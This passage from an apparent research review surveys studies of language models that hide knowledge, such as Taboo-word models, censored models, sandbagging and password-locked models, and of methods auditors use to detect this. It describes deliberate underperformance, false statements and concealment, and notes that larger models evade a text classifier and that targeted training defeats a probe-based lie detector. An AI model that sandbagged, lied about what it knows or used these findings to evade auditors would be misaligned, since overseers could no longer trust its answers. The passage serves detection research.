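| Reply and user persona | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The Taboo and User Gender columns give the percentage of correct guesses, and a coin flip would score 50% on gender. The Side Constraint column gives a similarity rating out of 100 for the best of five guesses, so its numbers aren't success rates.

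The text methods did best in all three families, but no method worked well on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues think training had strongly suppressed the English word, and asking for it in another language helped. When the models were giving hints, the logit lens raised correct guesses from 42% to 84%.

The researchers' explanation for the weak internal results is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations at that moment. The same could happen in the closed-book run of context ablation, since a model doesn't have to recall the bankruptcy to write "I can't tell without the filing".

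However, a model's activations can sometimes reveal what it knows even when it refuses to answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used a language model trained to interpret another model's activations. With the more cooperative models, this interpreter named the exact Taboo word 93% of the time when they gave hints, and it still did well when they refused. It had more difficulty with models that guarded the word more strictly.

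Concealment also occurs in released models. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly. Dropping the chat format and letting the model continue a text was among the best ways to get true answers, though no method removed every falsehood. In the closed-book run, a concealing model might likewise claim falsely that the company recovered, instead of abstaining. The auditor could use the same method there, with a text that begins "In the year after this filing, the company".

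### Detecting concealment from text alone

In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested whether a model that hides what it knows about one topic writes differently about everything else. They trained some models to conceal their knowledge of athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy unless the user gave a password, and instructed others to do so in the prompt. They then had all of these models write short stories on unrelated subjects and tested whether a small classifier could distinguish those stories from the unmodified models' stories.

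The classifier was about 98% accurate when models had been trained to conceal what they knew. This may have little to do with secrecy, because the training had also made their writing less fluent and more repetitive. When models were prompted to conceal what they knew, accuracy was about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Those models had 7–12 billion parameters, and the classifier often failed when both the model and the topic were new to it.

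The classifier did no better than chance on Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, which were all prompted to conceal what they knew, even after it was trained on text from the model it was judging. A larger classifier didn't help. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, concealment by prompt was harder to detect in larger models, while concealment by training remained easy to detect.

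Ashok and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at concealing knowledge. A less worrying explanation is that larger models follow the instruction more precisely. An instruction to say nothing about athletes doesn't require any change to a story about dragons, so the text may contain nothing to detect.

Either way, an auditor can't clear a large model by reading its answers on other subjects. The result is not evidence against comparing activations, because the classifier had no access to activations, questions about the hidden topic, or two runs of the same question. But comparing activations might also fail, since an internal signal could also become fainter in larger models.

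If the model is concealing something because of an instruction in a prompt the auditor controls, the auditor can delete the instruction and ask again. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses this method to compare the activations of prompted model organisms with and without the instruction that causes their odd behavior. This isolates the effect of the instruction, whereas context ablation removes the evidence and leaves any instruction to conceal in place.

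### Recognition instead of recall

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, comes closest to separating a concealing model from an ignorant one. His method borrows from a police technique in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives, and examiners look for a stronger reaction to the true one. The model gets a question with several possible answers, and the method compares its activations at the end of each option:

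w = average over known questions of [h(correct option) − average h(wrong options)]

score of an option = w · h(option)

Here h is the residual stream, and the known questions are ones the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. The model seems to recognize the highest-scoring option as correct.

Across eight models told to give wrong answers, this identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.70–0.87. On questions that the models couldn't answer, it scored only 0.28–0.40, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. It also worked on Gemma-2-9b after different kinds of training:

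| Gemma-2-9b | Accuracy | Accuracy on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to sandbag | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Locked with a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| After unlearning | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The knowledge therefore remained readable when the model hid it, but unlearning removed nearly all trace of it. The method can't distinguish a fact the model has unlearned from one it never knew, but the auditor doesn't need it to.

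In the filing example, the auditor could withhold the document and ask the model what happened to the company next, with bankruptcy, a takeover, a merger and an uneventful year as options. A high score for bankruptcy would suggest that the model knows the company went bankrupt. The auditor should ask the same question about similar companies that survived, because the model might give bankruptcy a high score for any company of that kind.

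A single score would still be weak evidence. To detect concealment without knowing the right answer, Dingeto compares the highest score with the score of the option the model chose. On his own sandbagging model, this ranked a random concealed answer above a random unknown one 72% of the time, compared with 65% for a detector based only on behavior. The method needs an earlier copy of the model for calibration, and training a model specifically to defeat it reduced the signal to the level of unknown questions. Like any test of recall, it can't show whether the knowledge affected the full run.

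### The experiment nobody has reported

No published study seems to have taken models built to conceal knowledge, run them with and without the relevant evidence, and compared both their answers and their activations. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that sandbagging research has focused on observable behavior and on recovering hidden abilities.

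A related result suggests that the comparison could be worthwhile. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studied a trait that models had picked up from other models in training. When the researchers emptied the system prompt, the trait appeared in only 3 of 540 responses, but a probe's score for it remained at about a third of its usual level, so the activations still carried some of the trait. However, the study examined a trait rather than a hidden fact, and nobody had trained these models to hide anything.

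The missing experiment could reuse the invented companies suggested earlier for training probes:

1. Train a model on made-up news that reveals how half of several hundred companies ended and reports only ordinary events for the rest.
2. Train a copy of this model to say "I can't tell" when asked about any of the companies without a filing. Add a password that turns this off, to confirm that the copy still knows the outcomes.
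3. Ask both models about each company with and without its filing, using the earlier controls for the closed-book run.
4. Train a probe on the copy's activations to tell companies with known outcomes from the others.
5. Repeat this with concealment by prompt and with models of several sizes.

The fourth step compares companies within one model because the copy gives the same reply about all of them. If the researchers compared the copy with a separate ignorant model, a probe could succeed by detecting the concealment training rather than the knowledge. The usual probe controls, including a test on new companies, would still apply.

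The full runs should include borderline filings. If the copy predicts failure more often for companies it knows have failed, it is using knowledge that it denies having. This test would work even without access to activations, because a model that uses hidden outcomes should predict better than the documents alone would allow. But it would require many companies and wouldn't identify which answers relied on memory.

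Success on such models might not carry over to concealment that arises in other ways. For an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and User Gender models only on data about their secrets, which made the Taboo secret unrealistically easy to read from the activations. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data, and anyone running the new experiment should do the same.
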